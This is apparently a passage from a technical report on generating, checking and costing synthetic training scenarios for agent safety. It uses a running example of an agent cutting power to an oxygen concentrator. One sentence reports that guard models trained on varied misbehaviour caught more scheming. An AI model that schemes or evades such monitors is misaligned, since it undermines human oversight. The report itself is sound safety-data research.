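The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each version gets a score, such as 1 if the agent behaves safely and 0 if not, with variance v. If all mk versions were independent, the variance of their average would be v/(mk). If versions of the same seed have correlation r, their covariances raise it to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/(mk). The effective number is the count of independent scenarios that would give the same variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the single-group case for repeated answers from a language model, and *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent items. For m seeds, the limit is m/r.

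The table applies the formula to the developer's 40 seeds.

| Versions of each seed | Total scenarios | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 40 | 67 | 143 |
| 10 | 400 | 40 | 73 | 211 |
| 20 | 800 | 40 | 76 | 276 |
| No limit | No limit | 40 | 80 | 400 |

At r = 1, the versions are effectively copies, so 400 scenarios count as only 40 effective ones. At r = 0.5, the first five versions of each seed provide most of the benefit, and going from ten versions per seed to twenty adds 400 scenarios but only about 3.5 effective ones. Writing four new seeds with ten versions each would add about 7, with a tenth of the text. So if versions closely resemble their seeds, a developer should look for new seeds instead of generating more versions.

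The formula is only a rough guide to how neural networks learn. It describes how precisely an average can be estimated, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies it to families of paraphrased test prompts, treats it as a rough approximation even there. A model can learn more or less than the formula predicts. Kopiczko and colleagues got large gains from showing the same examples many times, which should add nothing under the formula. And if all 40 seeds involve thermostats, they aren't independent, so even the figure of 40 is too high.

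The similarity r is also hard to estimate for training. A seed and its benign counterpart share almost all their text but teach different things, so comparing their text would overstate r. The agent's behaviour before training would give a more useful estimate. If it tends to pass every version of a seed or fail every version, r is high and the versions probably test the same ability. A mislabelled variant could make r look low, because the agent would fail it while passing the others, so someone has to check the labels first.

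### What happens as the number of distinct scenarios grows

In studies of tool-using agents, gains flatten as they do in the table. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000, with smaller gains after the first 500. In *EnvScaler* (2026), the largest jump came in the first 20 environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, perhaps because the later ones had overlapping tools and tasks. More environments helped in all three studies, but these results don't isolate the effect of variety, because a larger collection usually brings more training text too.

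The training environments didn't need to resemble the test environments very closely. *EnvScaler* found that its gains did not mainly depend on this similarity. *ToolSpace* (2026) compared a random half of its environments with a half that included more benchmark-relevant ones. Their results differed by at most 1.7 points on four benchmarks, and both came close to the results of the full collection. This is encouraging for a developer who can't predict which homes an agent will work in.

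Variety in the kind of task seems to matter more for transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that during RL on a narrow set of agent tasks, scores rose in the training environments but fell in unfamiliar ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), RL on 20,000 generated problems of four different kinds improved a model's mathematics more than RL on 25,000 real programming-contest problems did. Mathematics was outside the training domain in both cases.

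Evidence about safety data is thinner and less consistent. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained a guard model that explains its judgment before classifying a text as harmful or harmless. After seeing 500 examples 50 times each, the model averaged 0.828 on F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A model trained on the full dataset averaged 0.841, and one trained on 5,000 examples scored 0.842, so examples beyond 5,000 did not raise the score. Repetition did very well here, but the model only had to judge text, and its 500 examples were a random sample from a broad collection, which covers much more than forty scenarios about one kind of harm would.

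New kinds of safety data don't reliably help guard models either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on more kinds of misbehaviour and tested whether they caught kinds they hadn't seen. The models consistently caught more scheming, but the added variety didn't improve detection of other kinds and sometimes made it worse. Without evidence from agents, a developer shouldn't assume that server scenarios will teach an agent about plugs.

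None of these studies varies the number of distinct agent safety scenarios while holding the number of training updates fixed. The study that controls variety most cleanly uses ordinary language tasks. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate seven equal-sized datasets for each of two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. The datasets ranged from many near-paraphrases to widely varied examples. In the main comparison, more variety generally lowered the trained models' loss on real test data.

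Even so, the generated data always did worse than the same amount of real data. The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, but that variety came from unrealistic examples and didn't help the model complete real stories. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the distance between generated and real stories was 2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 between generated and real questions.

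Zhu and colleagues also added generated examples to a small real dataset, as the device developer would. For the questions, they started with 2,204 real examples. Adding generated ones helped at first, but a 1-billion-parameter model got worse once they reached about 80% of the data. For the stories, the models got steadily worse as the generated share grew. With 40 seeds and 360 variants, 90% of the device category would be generated.

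## How are new scenarios generated, and how does their quality drift?

A developer who wants 360 variants of 40 device scenarios needs a generator, usually a language model, and a way to detect flawed output. *Quality drift* is the fall in accuracy, realism or fit to the category as the generator produces more variants. The generator can start from a description of the harm or from an existing scenario, and the choice affects what kinds of flaws its variants have.

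### A pipeline that starts from labels

*AgentDoG 1.5* generates scenarios starting from labels. Its main product is a guard model, but the lab also uses the generator to make training data for agents.

The generator first draws a risk source, a failure mode and a harm, each independently of the others. For the oxygen scenario, these might be incomplete information from the environment, acting without checking, and physical harm. The generator also sets whether the trajectory will end safely and picks some candidate tools from a library. A planning model then turns these choices into a sketch that lists the user's task, the tools, the steps in order, and the point where the risk enters. In the oxygen scenario, that point would be the tool result that lists "guest room 2" but not what it powers.

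Next, the generator writes the full trajectory, including the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their results. It can write two versions from one sketch. In the unsafe version, the agent misses the risk and causes the harm. In the safe version, it refuses, verifies, warns the user, chooses a safer action or stops. These pairs are useful for training a guard model because both versions share the same setting and request, so the model has to classify them by what the agent did. SFT for an agent should use only the safe version.

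A program then checks whether each tool call has the right format, whether its values are of an allowed type and size, and whether the things it refers to exist. It would reject a call that switches off plug 7 in a house with six plugs. Next, a model checks whether the steps are coherent, the facts are plausible, and the labels match what happens. The laboratory keeps a trajectory only if the agent's visible behaviour supports the label, so bad intent alone doesn't count as unsafe. This filtering matters more because causes and harms are drawn independently, which can produce mismatched pairs that force the planner to invent a strained story.

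For agent training, the laboratory's generator instead starts by writing an ordinary, harmless trajectory. It then inserts a risk into a tool description, the user's request, a tool call or a tool result, and asks a model for the safe decision. The model should refuse the unsafe part and finish the rest of the task. This order could suit the device category well, because harmless smart-home commands are plentiful and dangerous ones are rare. A developer could take ordinary commands from a collection such as HomeBench and add one hazard to each.

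### Balancing and selecting the output

Labels are unevenly distributed in the raw output, and the laboratory corrects this by *soft balancing*, which reduces the imbalance without forcing equal shares. It tracks how often each label and combination of labels occurs, trims those that are too common, and keeps rare cases as long as the trajectory clearly supports their labels.

Soft balancing adds no scenarios. To raise 40 device scenarios to 3.9% of the pool by trimming alone, the developer would have to cut the other 9,960 to about 1,000. That avoids repetition and generation but discards nine-tenths of the data, which makes sense only if most of it is redundant.

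The laboratory then selects about 1,000 examples by their estimated influence on the guard model. It starts with a small set of target cases, each with two possible judgments, one that identifies the risk and one that misses it or plays it down. For each case it computes the gradient of the loss on the right judgment minus the gradient of the loss on the wrong one. A weighted average of these differences gives a single direction, g. Every candidate example z has its own gradient, g_z, and its score is

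s(z) = g_z · g.

A small training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg_z. This changes the loss on the right judgments, relative to the loss on the wrong ones, by about −η s(z). A high score therefore means that training on z should make the right judgments more likely. (Influence functions, the method behind the score, usually also correct for the curvature of the loss, which this formula leaves out.)

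The weights in the average deserve a closer look. Each target case counts in proportion to

π = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities, adjusted for length, that the model already gives to the right and wrong judgments. The laboratory's reason is that cases within the model's reach give a more useful signal than distant or noisy ones. In a thin category this could work against the developer. Suppose π is 0.8 for a case about leaked passwords and 0.1 for a case about a disconnected medical device. The password case gets eight times the weight, so the selection would tend to drop the device examples, although the model needs them more. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring examples overall and reserves no places for rare categories. A developer who borrows it could score each category separately, with target cases from that category.

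*AgentDoG 1.5* reports no experiment that trains the same guard model with and without soft balancing, or with and without influence selection. The 4-billion-parameter guard model judged 72.4% of trajectories correctly on ATBench, the laboratory's own test set, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. But it also has a different base model, written reasoning in its training data and a larger taxonomy, so the balancing may have contributed a lot or nothing.

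The laboratory did test a filter on its agent data. It generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories and used the new guard model to remove pairs whose supposedly safe trajectory didn't handle the risk properly, which left 28,705. It then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50,000 harmless tool-use trajectories, either alone or with the safety data. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Training data | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Successful attacks (AgentSecurityBench) | Correct tool calls (BFCL) | Harmless tasks completed (AgentDyn) |
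|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| Harmless only | 45.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 25.0 |
| Harmless and unfiltered safety data | 31.9 | 34.7 | 78.7 | 6.1 |
| Harmless and filtered safety data | 20.3 | 23.8 | 81.1 | 6.1 |

Filtering out one trajectory in eight lowered the harm score by more than a third. This is the most direct evidence that a modest share of bad trajectories matters in agent training. But completion of harmless tasks on AgentDyn collapsed whether or not the safety data was filtered.

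### Starting from a category or from a seed

Scenarios generated from a category description can be new, but they aren't tied to a case that someone has checked. Starting from a seed scenario keeps them close to a known case, though the result may only be a rewording of it.

Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, compared the two approaches on classifiers that detect or identify security threats. The data were tables of numbers, such as network statistics, not text. Their generator, Nimai, turns a record into a row of codes, blanks out some or all of them, and fills the gaps. Blanking out only some of the codes produces a variant of the original record, while blanking out all of them leaves only the category to guide the generator. The share of blanks therefore controls where the output falls between the two approaches.

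The table gives the relative change in F1 after adding generated records until each rare class was as large as the largest class. SMOTE, an older method that places artificial examples between real neighbours, is included for comparison.

| Task | From a seed | From the category | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that hijack internet routes (17 attackers among 180 training examples) | +32.6% | +27.7% | +12.6% |
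| Hidden cryptocurrency mining on connected devices (1,116 malicious among 43,866) | +17.4% | +3.9% | +14.2% |
| Nine kinds of malware (434 training examples) | +6.9% | +11.7% | −0.2% |
| Five kinds of malware, tested five months after the training data | +36.7% | +59.4% | +11.0% |

The last two SMOTE figures varied so much between runs that Kanchi and colleagues call them unreliable. Generating from seeds did better in the two tasks that separate attacks from harmless activity. Generating from the category did better when the malware had changed since training, and Kanchi and colleagues suspect a similar shift in the nine-class task. An agent will work in homes unlike those in the 40 seeds, which favours the category approach. But Nimai learned each category from the same few records that served as seeds, whereas a language model writing from a description draws on its pretraining, so its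 scenarios can differ much more from the seeds, for better or worse.

Kanchi and colleagues didn't compare their variants with plain copies. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) comes close to that comparison for text. One of its methods, EmbSMOTE, picks a point between two real examples of a class and returns the nearest real text in that class, so it only repeats originals. The hardest dataset sorts social-media comments into 28 emotions, and the most common emotion has over 500 times as many training examples as the rarest. On this dataset, average F1 was 0.182 with no added data and 0.292 with the repeated originals. It was 0.237 when an 8-billion-parameter language model paraphrased seeds and 0.232 when the model wrote from the label alone. The best of the six methods that used a language model reached 0.257.

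The seed approach had a clearer advantage over the label alone on a dataset with 13 emotions (0.557 against 0.522), but did slightly worse on one with six. Repetition beat both on all three datasets. A stronger generator might have done better, and recognising an emotion in a short comment is very different from finding a safe way to finish a task.

Results for the very rarest classes differ from the averages. For six of the 28 emotions, the classifier recognised no cases after training on repeated originals or on text written from the label. Two more elaborate generators, which targeted particular regions within a class, sometimes reached an F1 between 0.07 and 0.33. The rarest classes had as few as three examples, and repeating so few may give the model nothing general to learn.

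In the closest test of exact duplication, *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained a classifier to assign 64 labels to patents, using only 165 real patents with a median of three per label. It scored an F1 of 0.120. Adding text that a language model had written for each set of labels raised the score to 0.702. Repeating the 165 real patents to match the size of the larger training set raised it nearly as much, to 0.678.

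Much of the jump came from training for longer. The original classifier got at most about 110 updates, from 165 patents in batches of 16 over no more than ten passes. Generated text added only 0.024 beyond the gain from repetition. Within a fixed budget, the best mixture was 20–30% real text and the rest generated, and training on generated text alone worked very badly. Paraphrases also did worse as Yousefiramandi and Cooney made more of them from the same 165 patents. The developer's 40 originals and 360 variants are only 10% real, well below the best share.

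*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura et al., 2025) combined both approaches to train classifiers that sort harmful prompts into four categories. It started with 600 real prompts per category. A fine-tuned model reconstructed prompts from their category names and numerical summaries. The summaries hold too little information for exact copies, so the reconstructions were similar but not identical to the originals. A second model then rewrote both the originals and the reconstructions according to instructions, and automatic checks screened the rewrites. This quadrupled the training set and raised average F1 by 9 to 12 points across two datasets and two classifiers. The paper did not compare this method with repeating the originals, so some of the gain may come from longer training, as it did with the patents.

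### Five ways a variant can go wrong

Variants can fail in ways that call for different checks. The examples in the table are all faulty variants of the oxygen scenario.

| Form of drift | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario slides into a commoner category | The agent reveals the relative's illness to a visitor, which is a privacy harm | Hide the intended label and ask a model to choose from the full list |
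| The label or response is wrong | The "safe" agent cuts the plug, reads the notes and restores the power | Replay the trajectory and apply the safety rule after every step |
| The setting is implausible | The power history shows the concentrator using 2 watts | Compare values with real device data |
| The danger is too obvious | The plug is called "life support, never switch off" | Run the untrained agent several times |
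| Every text shares the generator's style | All the device notes are long and formal | Compare length and phrasing with harmless scenarios |

Generated examples can drift entirely into a more common category. In the study by Kanchi and colleagues, one generator trained on the connected-device data, of which 2.5% was malicious, produced no malicious records. A classifier trained on its output labeled everything harmless. A language model is unlikely to fail so completely, but its training text covers leaked data far more than smart plugs, so its scenarios may also drift toward leaked data.

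*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) uses two simple measures that could catch this. The first is the average distance from each generated text to the nearest real text in its category, where a higher value means less paraphrasing. The second is the average similarity between the generated texts and the centre of the real ones, where a higher value means a better fit. Improving one score tends to worsen the other, so the developer should look at both. Both measures compare variants only with the seeds, so they are less reliable when the seeds are narrow. If all 40 seeds involve thermostats, a good variant about a refrigerator full of insulin will be far from the centre. A low similarity score is therefore a reason to read the variant before deciding whether to reject it.

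Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that generated sets further from the real patents were associated with larger gains when real data was scarcest (a correlation of +0.95), but with smaller gains when there were about 1,400 real patents (−0.73). They attribute the first result mainly to volume, since the method whose output was furthest from the real patents also produced the most text. The direction of the relation changed with the amount of real data, so closeness to a handful of seeds is a poor guide to how useful a variant will be.

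Wrong labels can make generated data worsen performance instead of improving it. When Kanchi and colleagues gave 20% of the examples in one class of the route-hijacking task the other class's label, generators that had previously helped the classifier made it worse by up to 37%. The equivalent in agent training is a trajectory that presents harmful behaviour as safe. Responses need at least as much checking as scenario settings, since Kutasov and colleagues got most of their improvement from better responses to the same kind of scenario.

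Implausible settings are harder to catch because the developer's test may not reveal the damage. Only one of the four templates in the patent study imitated real patents, and the others produced texts such as lists of questions and answers. The generated text improved classification but lowered document search quality by 25–37% when Yousefiramandi and Cooney added it to the collection. Search quality still fell when they kept only the patent-style text.

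The Shanghai laboratory deliberately gave up some realism in its RL environments, which are small programs with a limited number of states. An ordinary 8-core machine can run more than 10,000 of them at once. RL in these environments lowered Qwen3.5-4B's harm score on AgentHarm from 57.5% to 28.5%, so some of the safe behaviour carried over to an outside test. Its tool-call accuracy also fell, from 76.0% to 67.8%. The laboratory didn't run the same training in more realistic environments, so the simplification may not have caused the fall in accuracy.

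A danger that is too obvious teaches the agent little, because the agent already avoids it every time. But a variant the agent always fails isn't necessarily valuable, because the cause may be a wrong answer key rather than real difficulty. One method in Inoshita's comparison generated new texts from those a classifier got wrong. It scored 0.203 on the 28 emotions, the lowest of the six language-model methods. Someone should read the variants the agent always fails before they are used for training.

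Rewrites can take on the generator's style. In one dataset from Rad and colleagues, sentences averaged 25.9 words in the accepted rewrites and 14.5 in the originals, and the reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. Sentences in the rejected rewrites averaged 17.9 words. One of the checks required each rewrite to differ enough from its source, and long, formal wording is probably an easy way to pass it. Inoshita found that longer generated texts were associated with lower accuracy, while the share of unique texts had almost no relation to accuracy. Rewarding variants for being different may therefore change their style without changing the situations they describe.

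### Thirty-six faulty scenarios

Suppose 10% of the 360 variants are faulty. These 36 scenarios account for only 0.35% of draws from the whole pool, so they would barely change its average quality score. But they account for 9% of draws within the device category, where they are almost as numerous as the 40 originals that the developer has checked by hand.

The faults may also cluster. Each seed has nine variants, so a generator that gets four seeds wrong will produce 36 faulty scenarios. If the oxygen seed is one of the four and the mistake is in the response, the agent is trained on one trajectory in which it leaves the plug on and nine in which it doesn't. Reading one variant of each seed, 40 in all, would expose every seed whose variants all share a fault like this, while reading 40 variants at random would miss all of a given seed's variants about a third of the time. A mistake in a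 seed is just as bad under duplication, but there are only 40 seeds to check.

Catching scattered faults requires checking every variant, and the result depends on both the generator and the checker. In the table, the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the sound variants.

| Faulty variants before the check | Share of faults the checker catches | Variants kept | Faulty variants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
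| 36 of 360 | 80% | 299 | 7 (2.4%) |
| 36 of 360 | 50% | 310 | 18 (5.8%) |
| 108 of 360 | 50% | 281 | 54 (19%) |

Rad and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of screening. They trained the same classifiers on an equal number of unscreened rewrites, keeping the generator's original mix of good and bad. Average F1 was 1 to 5 points lower than with screened rewrites in all four comparisons. In two of them, classifiers trained with unscreened rewrites did no better than those trained on the smaller set without rewrites, and in a third they scored 4 points lower.

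Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, screened generated records of crashes involving automated vehicles. Their classifier predicts how badly anyone was hurt. Of 1,477 real crashes, 109 caused minor injuries and 32 caused worse ones. They generated more records than they needed and assessed each one with a committee of three models trained only on real crashes. From the committee's votes and probabilities, they measured how much support the intended label got, how far it was ahead of the runner-up, and how many models agreed on it. They also measured how close each record was to its neighbours.

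The best combination, which left out the vote count, raised the share of minor-injury crashes that the classifier found from 12.1% to 17.6%. Using all four measures raised it to 17.0%. Each test set contained only about 33 such crashes, so with the best combination the classifier found roughly six instead of four. The lead over the runner-up was the one measure that appeared in all five of the best combinations. For the device category, this suggests asking a checker how much better "physical harm" fits than the next category, which is stricter than asking whether it fits.

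Screening doesn't always help. In the patent study, filtering the generated text with a classifier did no better than mixing all of it with the real patents. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that when data is this scarce, volume matters more than the quality of each example. Errors matter less in their task than in agent training, though, because a poorly written patent about hearing aids still contains words about hearing aids, while a trajectory in which the agent cuts the wrong plug teaches the wrong action.

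### Why thin categories may drift more

Categories with few examples give a generator little to imitate. Kanchi and colleagues tried six existing generators on 17 examples of route hijackers. Only one reliably improved the classifier, and three reliably made it worse, by 15% to 72%. But Inoshita cites an earlier comparison in which language models beat older methods of adding data only when seed examples were extremely scarce. Both results can be true, since a poor variant may still help more when there is almost nothing else to learn from.

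A developer who runs short of seeds may want to generate new variants from old ones. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) summarises two 2024 papers on *model collapse*, in which training on generated data makes models gradually lose the ability to represent rare events. It also describes later work that addresses the problem with prompts that produce more varied samples, detectors that steer the selection towards more human-like text, and checks that remove errors. The warning applies to a thin category because it consists of rare events, but the developer can avoid building each round of generated data on the last by always generating from the 40 originals and keeping them in the training set.

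Checkers are also weaker where examples are few. Li, Ren and colleagues measured the share of a generated record's nearest real neighbours that belonged to the same injury class. Screening raised this share from 12.3% to 16.6% for minor injuries, but only from about 8.8% to 10.0% for the more serious class, where the committee had learned from about 22 real crashes. A language model doesn't depend on those few examples, but it can mislabel harms. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 named the same harm as the annotators for only 30.2% of unsafe trajectories, and the Shanghai laboratory's best guard model did so for 62.9%. Some of these disagreements are probably borderline cases, and newer models may do better. Still, a single model's answer isn't reliable enough to decide whether a variant has stayed in its category.

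A checker may also share the generator's mistakes. To avoid a similar overlap, Li, Ren and colleagues excluded from their committee any model in the same family as the final classifier. The Shanghai laboratory filtered its agent data with a guard model trained on the same generator's output. The filter still helped on outside tests, but it may have missed errors that the generator makes consistently.

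Finally, some generators refuse to write harmful scenarios. Rad and colleagues found that safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were less effective at writing malicious prompts, and used Mixtral for the rewriting instead. The oxygen scenario shouldn't cause this problem, because the user means no harm, but it might arise in a scenario where someone asks the agent to switch off an ex-partner's heating in winter. Open refusals are easy to filter out, but a generator could also partly comply by writing a milder request or a user who openly admits to meaning harm. The developer would then get many accident scenarios but few with believable malicious users, and might not notice if both are counted in the same category.

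## What does each option cost, and how can they be combined?

Duplicates and variants need the same amount of training if the number of draws is equal. In the running example, either option adds 360 draws to a pass of 10,000, which makes SFT about 3.6% longer. In RL, the agent makes the same number of attempts whether it trains on ten copies of a seed or on the seed and nine variants.

Before training starts, duplication requires only the 40 checked seeds. Generating variants requires those seeds plus a generator, automatic checks, expert review and, for RL, an environment the agent can act in.

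### The price of an accepted variant

The cost of one accepted variant is

(g + v) / a + r × h.

Here g is the cost of generating a candidate, v the cost of checking it automatically, and a the share of candidates that pass. An expert reads a share r of the accepted variants at a cost of h each. Dividing by a accounts for the cost of rejected candidates.

Suppose generating and checking a candidate costs $0.50 and 40% of candidates pass. An expert then reads a quarter of the accepted variants, spending 15 minutes on each at $60 an hour, or $15 per review. Each accepted variant costs 0.50/0.40 + 0.25 × 15 = $5, so the 360 variants cost $1,800, including $1,350 for expert review. Adding a benign counterpart for every variant could double the total.

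These figures are invented, but published ones help check some of them. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 chat responses as refusals for roughly $0.70, a small fraction of a cent each. A trajectory with tool calls and simulated results is much longer. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes a price of $15 per million tokens. At that price, $0.50 buys about 33,000 tokens, enough to write a 5,000-token trajectory and have a model read it several times.

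The best published acceptance rate for agent scenarios comes from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who generated training data for a guard model in *StepGuard*. Each candidate was a group of four trajectories: one unsafe, one in which the agent refuses the risky step, one in which it finds a safe way to continue, and one harmless task with the same tools. In a batch of 5,250 groups about prompt injection, 96.2% passed a check of format and consistency. A model then scored those groups from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including realism and whether the harm fits the tool. A group needed at least 14 points out of 18 and no zeros. Only 32.3% of the scored groups passed, so 31% of the batch was accepted.

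With that rate in the formula, a variant costs $5.36 instead of $5. The last filter in *AgentDoG 1.5* kept about 88% of its pairs of trajectories, and at that rate a variant costs $4.32. A nearly threefold difference in acceptance rate changes the cost per variant by about a fifth because rejected candidates cost little compared with reviews.

Strictly filtered data still needs review. In Zheng and colleagues' pipeline, GLM-5.1 planned the scenarios, wrote the trajectories, labelled the steps and scored the result. Human annotators labelled separate test trajectories but didn't check the generated training labels, so the 31% measures how strict the model was with its own work and doesn't show how often it was right.

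### What cheaper models change

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

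Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The rate at which prices fall also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

The table shows how a 13-fold fall would change the developer's bill for 360 variants if the acceptance rate and the $15 cost per review stayed the same.

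| Variants an expert reads | Review cost | Total today | Total after a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $450 | $35 |
| One per seed (40) | $600 | $1,050 | $635 |
| A quarter (90) | $1,350 | $1,800 | $1,385 |
| All 360 | $5,400 | $5,850 | $5,435 |

When a quarter of the variants are reviewed, review makes up about 97% of the total cost, up from 75%. Free generation would save only $450. To save more, the developer has to review fewer variants or make each review quicker. A generator that made fewer mistakes would justify fewer reviews, but the developer can only learn whether it does by reviewing its output. A model could also do some of the reviewing, though current models often disagree with human annotators about which harm a trajectory shows.

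### Environments for RL

An agent trained by RL needs an environment to act in, and building one can cost far more than writing the scenario. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered figures from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build RL environments. They report about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Most individual tasks, including the instructions and scoring rule, cost between $200 and $2,000.

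At those prices, buying 360 tasks would cost between $72,000 and $720,000. A new $20,000 environment used for 360 variants adds about $56 to the cost of each. But many variants don't need a new environment, because the developer can change the device list, the notes or the user's request in the simulated house where the seeds already run. A different heating app would require a new environment. Small simulators like those in *AgentDoG 1.5* also need only about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of environments that run real software in containers.

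RL also makes review harder, because the expert has to check the scoring rule as well as the story. The people Barber and Denain interviewed emphasized above all that a high reward must mean the agent really did the task. A scoring rule needs many rounds of correction to meet that requirement.

Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, argues that cheap tasks waste compute. It assumes 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a lab reuses the task five times. At those prices, a $15 review is worth paying for. The device scenarios are much shorter. Eight attempts of 5,000 tokens in each of three passes cost $1.80 at the same token price, so a faulty variant wastes little compute. The better reason to review it is that it may teach the agent to cut power to the wrong plug.

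### Paying people to write scenarios

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026), argues that AI companies should stop relying on generated text for this kind of training because it is less varied than human writing and has a recognisable style. It proposes paying scholars and moral thinkers from different traditions to write out in detail how they would handle hard situations. People could also play the assistant in long conversations, which would then become agent logs. This would produce text faster than writing essays.

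The post is short and reports no experiment. It suggests using two gigabytes of text or more. Two gigabytes is about 500 million tokens, or 100,000 trajectories of 5,000 tokens, which would cost $20 million at $200 per trajectory. A leading laboratory could afford that, but most developers could not. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Paying people doesn't guarantee human-written text, either, and one researcher they interviewed worried about contractors who use language models.

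For a thin category, it is more practical to have people write new seeds and a model write the variants. The earlier formula for the effective number of scenarios lets us compare the prices at a similarity of 0.5. Expanding each seed from ten versions to twenty costs $2,000, or roughly $580 per effective scenario gained. Four new human-written seeds at $200 each, with nine variants per seed, cost $980, or about $135 per effective scenario.

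On these assumptions, new seeds are better value as long as a person charges less than about $1,000 for each one. If the similarity between versions is only 0.1, that limit drops to about $115, and more variants are usually better value. These limits are approximate because the formula is only a rough guide to learning.

### How many variants to add

Filling a category to its target share seems the obvious amount, but it isn't always the best one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, work this out for a classifier with one common class and one rare class, where errors on both count equally. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples pulls the classifier away from its best parameters, and the leading part of the resulting error grows with the square of

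b = (π₀ − ½) ∇φ + π̃ ∇ψ.

π₀ is the common class's share of the training data, and π̃ is the share that is synthetic. ∇φ is the difference between the loss gradients of the common class and the rare class at the best parameters. ∇ψ is the difference between the gradients of synthetic and real rare examples, so it measures the generator's flaws.

Developers usually add synthetic examples until the classes are equal in size. This removes the error from imbalance but leaves the error from the generator's flaws, which grows with the synthetic share. If ∇φ and ∇ψ lie along the same line, a different number of synthetic examples can make the two errors cancel. In Ma and Zhang's example, the real rare examples are centred one unit from the common class and the synthetic ones half a unit from it. The best number of synthetic examples is then four times the number needed to equalise the classes. With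 equal classes, some error remains however much data the developer collects.

In other problems ∇φ is zero, so the imbalance does no first-order harm, and each flawed synthetic example only adds error. Ma and Zhang simulated such a case with 100 rare examples and 2,000 common ones. Adding more synthetic examples from realistic generators mostly made the classifier worse, even when the generator was almost exactly right.

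The theory also applies when the target isn't equal classes. For a developer who wants device scenarios to carry 3.9% of the weight, it gives a starting number of 360 generated scenarios, which is the 400 draws minus the 40 seeds. The best number may be higher or lower, depending on the generator's flaws. The same formula applies to copies if the generator's flaws are replaced with the difference between the 40 seeds and the full range of device harms.

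Nobody can observe these gradients directly, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several multiples of the balancing number and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out real examples. They tested this on about 51,000 hospital admissions, predicting death, sepsis and septic shock with four simple generators. The best multiple was sometimes below 1 and sometimes above. For one type of classifier predicting death, it was often between 0.4 and 0.6. The theory assumes a classifier with a small, fixed number of inputs, so these multiples should not carry over to an agent, but the number of variants is probably still worth tuning.

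### Capping repeats and filling the rest

The simplest combination is to repeat existing scenarios, which is free, until repetition stops working. The developer sets a *repeat cap*, the largest number of times any scenario may appear over the whole run, and generates only enough variants to stay within it. In SFT, the developer can do a trial run on the seeds and set the cap at the number of passes where training token accuracy levels off. Accuracy leveled off after about 16 passes in the reasoning experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, though another model or learning rate would give a different number.

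The device category gets 1,200 draws over three passes. The table shows what different caps would require at $5 per variant.

| Most showings of any scenario | Distinct scenarios needed | Variants to generate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0 | $0 |
| 16 | 75 | 35 | $175 |
| 6 | 200 | 160 | $800 |
| 3 | 400 | 360 | $1,800 |

A cap of 16 also makes it affordable for an expert to review all 35 variants. This would raise their total cost to about $570, less than a third of the cost of 360 variants with a quarter reviewed.

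In RL, the pass rate can set the cap on repeats. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. That upper limit suits training for ability, where the developer can move on to a harder task, but it is too low for safety. An agent that passes the oxygen scenario 70% of the time still cuts the plug in three attempts out of ten, so the developer should keep repeating the scenario until failures are rare. The lower limit is more useful for spotting broken variants. If the agent never passes one, the developer can ask a person to attempt it without seeing the answer, to check whether a safe solution exists.

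The work of preparing variants is another reason to use them mainly in SFT and to use copies mainly in RL. A variant for SFT needs only one good trajectory, while a variant for RL also needs a reliable scoring rule and an environment to run in. Copies are more useful in RL, because repeating a scenario produces new attempts only there. No study has tested this division for agent safety.

### Doubtful variants

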